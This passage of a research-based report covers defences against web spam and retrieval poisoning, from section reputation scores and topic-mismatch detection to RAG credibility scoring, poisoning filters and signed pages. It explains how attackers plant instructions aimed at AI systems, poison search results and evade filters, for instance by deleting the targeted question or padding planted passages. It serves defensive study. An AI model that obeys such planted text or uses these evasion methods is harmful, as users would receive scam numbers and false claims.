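Here n is the number of pages checked in the section, and k controls how many checks it takes to outweigh the domain's score. Suppose example.edu has a score of 0.95, k is 20, and the pages in an upload folder average 0.2 because most are spam. The folder scores 0.95 with no pages checked, 0.80 after five checks, 0.50 after 30, and 0.325 after 100. New injected pages therefore benefit from the university's reputation until someone has checked enough of them.

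Starting every new section at 0.5 would bring the upload folder down to 0.44 after five checks. But a new physics department whose pages all deserve 0.95 would score only 0.59 after five checks and need 40 checks to reach 0.80.

A spammer can also exploit how the site is divided into folders. If 2,000 injected pages are in one folder, 100 checks expose them, but if the spammer spreads them over 400 folders of five pages each, every folder still scores 0.80 after someone has checked all 2,000. Grouping pages by template or uploading account would be harder to evade, although usually only the host site knows the account.

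Scoring each section of a site separately suits hijacked subdomains and paid hosting, where the rented pages often share a folder. It does little about a spam comment on a genuine page. An expired domain needs a new score for the whole site. The checker must also see what visitors from a search engine see, or cloaking will hide the spam.

### Topic mismatch

Casino advertisements are out of place on a university's website, and software can detect that mismatch without judging whether the advertisements are true. *Seeking Nonsense, Looking for Trouble* (Liao, Yuan and colleagues, 2016) used it to find spam on sites with restricted domain endings such as .edu and .gov.

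Their software starts with words that are common in spam and keeps those furthest in meaning from the words that describe the ending, such as "education" and "student". It then searches for, say, "casino" on .edu sites. For each site it finds, it compares the top ten results for "casino" on that site with the top ten for the site in general. It counts the words in the addresses and extracts of each set and calculates

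distance = 1 − (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

where A and B are the two lists of word counts. The distance is 0 if both sets use the same words in the same proportions and 1 if they have no words in common. The software flags a site when the distance exceeds 0.9.

On a server at Spring Arbor University, the casino results were full of words like "dealers" and "roulette" that never appeared in the general results, and the distance between the two sets was 0.97. The University of Nevada, Las Vegas, offers courses in casino management, and its casino results shared words such as "education" and "university" with the rest of the site, so the distance was only 0.14.

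The researchers examined 100,000 host names and flagged 11,473 as infected. They estimate that 1.5% of those were false alarms. In a separate sample, the software caught 53 of 58 infections. It needed an average of 2.3 searches to find each infected site, which makes this one of the easiest signals to collect. The figures describe the web in 2015. The researchers found the host names by searching for spam words, so the 11% they flagged is not the infection rate among all such sites. For .edu domains, they estimate that rate at about 3%.

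The method works because bulk spam repeats the same sales language across many search results. A research article that mentions Viagra won't fill ten results with that language, but neither will a single fake support PDF, so the method may miss the PDF. A plausible medical page is even harder to detect. If an outsider adds a leaflet recommending a useless supplement to a hospital's website, it will use much the same words as the hospital's real leaflets. Liao and colleagues argue that drug advertising stands out even on health sites, and they found some on a site of the US National Institutes of Health. But they also found advertisements for "cheap xanax" on druglibrary.org, an online drug library whose topic matched the advertisements.

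General-interest sites are also a problem because a newspaper may cover casinos, pet insurance and medicines in one day. When the researchers extended the method to domain endings such as .com, 9% of the flagged sites they checked were clean.

Attackers can also automate the writing of on-topic spam. Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) built MAWSEO, a system that adds promotional text to wiki articles while keeping it consistent with the subject, and found that it could evade vandalism detectors.

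Search engines now have to look for mismatches among billions of addresses, so detailed comparison takes a lot of computation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues worked with the Chinese search company Baidu on a narrower problem, detecting search pages that repeat a spammer's query (*Into the Dark*, 2024). Their detector discards most addresses with quick checks before examining the rest, and it can process a day's data in two hours. Between May and September 2023, it found 3.2 million addresses for such pages on 10,209 websites.

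### Page age, sudden growth and delay

An old page deserves more trust than a new one only if someone would have removed a bad page by then. On the Indonesian sites that Zagi and colleagues monitored, the first cleanup took more than a week for 13% of defaced pages. A search engine that waited a week before trusting new pages would have avoided most of that spam. Even a 65-day wait would have let through more than a third of the subdomain hijacks that Frieß and colleagues found.

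Instructions aimed at AI systems can last much longer. Khodayari and colleagues found such instructions on web pages in October 2025, then looked up archived copies of those pages. Of the copies from three months earlier, 93% already contained an injected instruction, as did 65% of those from a year earlier. A rule that excluded text less than three months old would have removed only about 7% of these cases. The figures look worse than they would for spam on hacked sites, because site operators had written most of the instructions themselves and had no reason to delete them, and because a search on any one date finds more long-lived pages than short-lived ones.

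Reputable sites may be slower to clean up. In the spam campaigns that Liao and colleagues followed, 12% of infected sites with restricted domain endings were clean within ten days, compared with over 25% of those with endings such as .com. Page age is therefore weaker evidence of legitimacy on reputable sites, which spammers value most.

A page's age must come from a crawler's or archive's records, because an intruder can put any date on a page. Age should also be measured for the text itself, since a new comment can appear on a ten-year-old page.

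A sudden increase in the number of pages is another warning sign. A department website that gains 30,000 pages in a week has probably been hijacked, unless it has just published something like a digitized library archive. Spammers can avoid triggering this signal by adding pages slowly or using more sites. In the Baidu data, spammers created many addresses on each popular site but only a few on each less popular one. Some of the sites that spread links to these addresses added them steadily, while others added them in bursts.

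Someone building a training set can wait a month, fetch each page again and drop those that have disappeared, but a search assistant has to answer a question about today's flights right away. Spammers benefit from this urgency. Zhang and colleagues report that spammers' promotions can appear on the first page of search results within two hours, and that the promotions detected in their study reached at least 6 million users in four days.

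Rating a site's current owner requires the opposite approach, in which recent pages count for more. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* describes a test of this on 300 websites. A language model rated the accuracy of each article without knowing the site's name, and the researchers gave each article a weight of

1 / (years before the site's newest article + 1)

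The weights raised the accuracy of the predicted site ratings from 90% to 95%.

Giving newer pages more weight could expose an expired domain quickly. Suppose a former school's website has 100 pages from 2015 and a casino promoter adds ten in 2026. The casino pages are only 9% of the total, but if each has a weight of 1 and each school page has a weight of 1/12, the casino pages supply 55% of the weight.

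Rating sites this way takes considerable computation. The researchers used 25,141 articles, or about 84 per site, and their full system runs four language-model checks on each article, which comes to roughly 335 checks per site. Rating the 37.1 million domains in one Common Crawl release would take about 12 billion checks.

### Agreement among independent sources

Before repeating a claim, an assistant can look for other pages that support it. Suppose one page in ten on some subject is wrong, always in the same way. The chance that three independent pages all make that mistake is one in 1,000, but if two of them are copies of the third, it is still one in ten.

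Different domain names don't show that sources are independent. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes a test that traces each page to its "evidence root", the original source of its support for a claim. Two newspapers that paraphrase one press release share a root, while two reporters who separately interview witnesses to the same accident have different roots. By this test, the fake airline numbers on university servers, Goodreads and YouTube share one root, the scammer, even though counting websites would give three confirmations.

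Removing copied reports helps when an assistant can recognize them. In the experiments in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), all four language models judging news claims accepted fewer copied lies after the copies were removed. Reworded copies are harder to spot, so the researchers also checked whether each report added new names or quotations. In different versions of the test, this check cut the share of reworded lies that a model accepted from 67% to 41%, 20% or 14%.

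The 41% result came from a version in which the detector missed each copy independently of the others. Missing one copy out of ten is enough to make a single source look like two. If a detector recognizes 90% of copies (an invented figure), the chance that it misses at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

The check also recognized only 17% of ordinary news reports that drew on the same source as another report, and an attacker can weaken it by inventing a witness and a quotation. It misses sources that collude but write their own text, because their reports aren't copies. Removing copies can also make a model accept fewer true claims. On real articles, the drop was 10 percentage points for Llama 3.2, which had been counting reports.

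Requiring several independent sources is a poor rule for customer support phone numbers. An airline's number may have only one original source, the airline itself, and every other accurate listing is copied from it. An assistant should look for agreement between sources on questions that several people could have investigated separately, such as whether a medicine works. For a phone number, it should check the company's own site.

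### Credibility scores for retrieved documents

Search assistants and other systems that answer from retrieved documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Developers can add a credibility score to the step that selects the documents.

The simplest signal is a fixed weight for each type of source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested such weights, including 0.90 for a government source, 0.50 for a blog and 0.40 for a user's post. They planted ten misleading health documents, all labelled as written by users or by AI. The weights reduced the planted documents' share of the top five results only from 32% to 28%, and the share rose for two of the ten questions.

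Documents mislabeled as reputable were harder to suppress. For example, if an injected page on a government site has a similarity of 0.5 to the question and the site has a trust weight of 0.90, the page scores 0.45. It would rank above an honest blog post with a similarity of 0.8 and a trust weight of 0.5, which scores 0.40.

Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *AuthRank*, score a document by whether later documents build on it. They designed the method for reports about hackers and computer attacks, which seldom cite one another formally. A language model compares pairs of similar documents and judges, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the later one continues the earlier. The researchers treat these judgements as links and calculate PageRank. The final score, before they rescale it to run from 0 to 1, is

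PageRank × age factor + author's credibility

After a set period, the age factor falls by one percentage point a month. An author's credibility is the average score of their earlier documents. For each question, the software retrieves twice as many documents as it needs and keeps the higher-scoring half.

On a standard set of questions with one to five poisoned documents each, AuthRank improved accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases. That set had no dates or authors, so the result comes from the inferred links alone. In a small demonstration, the researchers planted a blog post claiming that a web address the attacker planned to use was harmless. The model called the address benign without AuthRank, but replied that it didn't know when AuthRank was used.

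AuthRank gives the PDF on example.edu no credit for its address. The researchers suggest adding the domain ending, such as .edu, as a signal in future, but this would bring back some of the weakness they avoided by ignoring the address. They also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the scores. An attacker who does could publish under a respected author's name or plant several documents that support one another. Honest newcomers are also at a disadvantage because no later document has built on their work yet. The researchers didn't measure how often AuthRank rejects a genuine new report.

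### Filters for poisoned documents

Other defences examine the retrieved text and try to remove anything planted. Researchers report nearly perfect results for many of these defences, but *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) shows that some of this success depends on how the test documents were written.

The code for PoisonedRAG, a widely used attack, begins every planted passage with the exact question it targets. A filter can detect that repetition without identifying any false claim. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the question, the search software still retrieved 93% of the passages, but most of the filters caught a smaller share of them. The next table gives their results on general-knowledge questions, along with the average time per question on an ordinary processor across all four subjects they tested.

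| Filter | What it checks | Poison missed, with question | Poison missed, without question | Clean documents removed, without question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | Uneven predictability, unusual similarity to the question | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.1% | 0.49 seconds |
| TrustRAG, first stage | Groups of similar documents | 0.0% | 7.0% | 15.3% | 0.13 seconds |
| RAGDefender | Groups of similar documents and shared terms | 4.5% | 17.2% | 11.7% | 0.02 seconds |
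| Duplicate filter | Near-copies | 67.8% | 98.9% | 0.9% | Under 0.001 seconds |
| ReliabilityRAG's consistency check | Contradictions between documents | 93.5% | 86.6% | 38.8% | 7.3 seconds |
| Reference test | Whether the document contains the question | 0.0% | 88.2% | 2.3% | Not reported |

The reference test caught every passage written as in the original attack, but it isn't a serious defence. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations. At least eight used passages that contained the question, and five others used passages with a different giveaway, such as repeated text or an unusual length.

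TrustRAG and RAGDefender held up better because the attack plants five similar passages for each question, and they remain similar when the question is deleted. An attack that planted only one page would not create this similarity. Padding the passages to normal length with shuffled words also raised TrustRAG's miss rate on medical questions from zero to 82.7%.

The paper's title refers to the difference between ranking documents by suspicion and deciding which to remove. Kumar and Sahaym's own experimental filter still ranked a padded passage as more suspicious than a clean document about 95% of the time. But it missed 98.6% of the padded passages because their scores now fell below the cut-off for removal. A cut-off that removed 5% of clean documents would have reduced the misses to 32.1%.

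Twelve of the 21 evaluations didn't report how many clean documents the filter removed when used as intended. That number matters because most retrieved pages are genuine. Suppose one in 1,000 is poisoned. At the rates in the table, RAGuard would remove about 80 clean documents for every poisoned one it caught if the passages contained the question, and about 260 if they didn't.

The study is small, with 40 test questions per subject, and the researchers rewrote most of the filters themselves. It also doesn't show that checking a page for the question's wording is useless. The airline scammers copied the exact wording of likely questions, so this test might catch their current pages. But it would also flag many honest "frequently asked questions" pages, and the scammers could easily reword theirs.

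### Signed authorship

A digital signature can show who published a page, wherever it appears. The publisher's software computes a short fingerprint of the page and signs it with a private key, which the publisher keeps secret. A reader's software uses the matching public key, which anyone can use, to check the signature and confirm that the page hasn't changed. The encryption certificate behind a browser's padlock shows that the browser has reached example.edu, but not who wrote the PDF there.

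If the university signs only pages that an editor has approved, a stranger's upload will have no signature, and neither will the pages that Gambling Goblin's module relays from another server. Someone who buys the university's expired domain gets the name and its old links but not the private key, so software that has stored the old key can detect that the publisher has changed.

These benefits disappear if the university's server signs everything automatically, because an intruder who can publish through the server or who steals an editor's password then gets valid signatures on spam. Keeping the key on a separate system and requiring a person to approve each page reduces the risk, but that is slow for a site with a million pages. Signatures also fail against paid hosting, because a newspaper that sells space to a casino can sign the casino's pages too.

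A signature doesn't show that a page is true. Kumar and Sahaym study defences that link each document to an authenticated source, but their threat model allows for an attacker who writes through a compromised source. The model also excludes fluent falsehoods with legitimate provenance, which no identity check could detect.

Signatures are more useful after someone has discovered an attack. If each department has its own key, the university can cancel a stolen key, and search engines can drop anything signed with it without rejecting the whole domain. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar use for watermarks, which can help trace retrieved information and leave an audit trail.

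The main obstacle to signed pages is low adoption. An assistant can't reject unsigned pages while most honest publishers don't sign theirs. Signing could begin with narrow cases, such as official support numbers, where a few thousand companies could each sign a short list.

### What host sites can do

Host sites can prevent some abuse with less effort than anyone else would need to detect it. Site search is a good place to start, by no longer repeating the query in the page's title and address, or by returning an error when a search finds nothing. Zhang and colleagues found that spammers could exploit search pages on 24.6% of the education domains they tested, 14.1% of the government domains and 11.8% of the 10,000 most popular domains. Search engines can also address the problem across all sites at once. Baidu now runs the researchers' detector daily, and Microsoft's Bing told them it had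 introduced a fix.

The usual fix for strangers' uploads is to store them privately, but this doesn't suit files that the public needs to see immediately. The university can serve those from a separate registered domain with no reputation of its own, so the uploads wouldn't benefit from the university's reputation score or lower it.

Staff should delete the DNS record for conference.example.edu before they cancel the cloud service it points to, and keep a list of who is responsible for each subdomain. Renewing an old domain name prevents a casino promoter from buying it.

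Publishers can put all third-party content in one clearly labelled section, which makes section scores more accurate. They have little reason to do this if the label reduces their traffic, so search engines would have to require the label or reward it.

Many universities will struggle with even simple measures. Liao and colleagues observed that departments often run their own servers with less experienced staff and outdated software, while the central IT office monitors only the network. They reported 136 infected host names to the response team for Chinese education sites, which notified the affected organizations. Of these, 27 responded and fixed the problem. The scale of these attacks can also overwhelm the people responsible. Zagi and colleagues cite preliminary observations that gambling promoters compromised more than 2,500 Indonesian websites in four months.

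### Matching the signal to the abuse

The ratings in this table are judgements based on how each method works, since no study has tested them all on the same pages.

| Signal | Paid hosting | Open posting | Intrusion | Abandoned addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section scores | Good if rented pages share a folder | Good for upload folders, poor for comments | Good for new folders, poor for edited pages | Good for subdomains; an expired domain needs a new score | Checking enough pages |
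| Topic mismatch | Poor on general-interest sites | Good for bulk spam | Good for bulk spam | Good if the subject changes | A few searches per site |
| Time signals | Poor | Good if moderators act quickly | Good if the owner cleans up | Good if recent pages count for more | Less current answers, or many article checks |
| Independent agreement | Poor if one supplier writes for many publishers | Poor against campaigns on many sites | Good for an isolated false page | Good for an isolated false page | Loses true claims that have one source |
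| Weights by source type | Poor | Good if the label identifies user posts | Poor | Poor until someone updates the label | Keeping labels accurate |
| Document scores and poisoning filters | Depends on the text | Depends on the text | Depends on the text | Depends on the text | Rejects some genuine documents |
| Signatures | Poor, because the publisher can sign | Good if only staff can sign | Good unless the intruder can sign | Good if the old key stays secret | Adoption and key management |
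| Measures by the host | Good if the publisher labels honestly | Good | Good, but needs constant maintenance | Good | Staff time |

Combining signals should catch more injected pages than any one signal alone, but the gain is easy to overestimate. Two signals that each miss 20% of injected pages would together miss only 4% if their misses were independent. In practice, one careful page can evade several signals at once. Suppose someone steals a hospital editor's password and publishes a single well-written page about a useless supplement. The page is on topic, has a valid signature and belongs to a section with an excellent record. Of the signals in the table, comparison with independent medical sources is the most likely to expose it.
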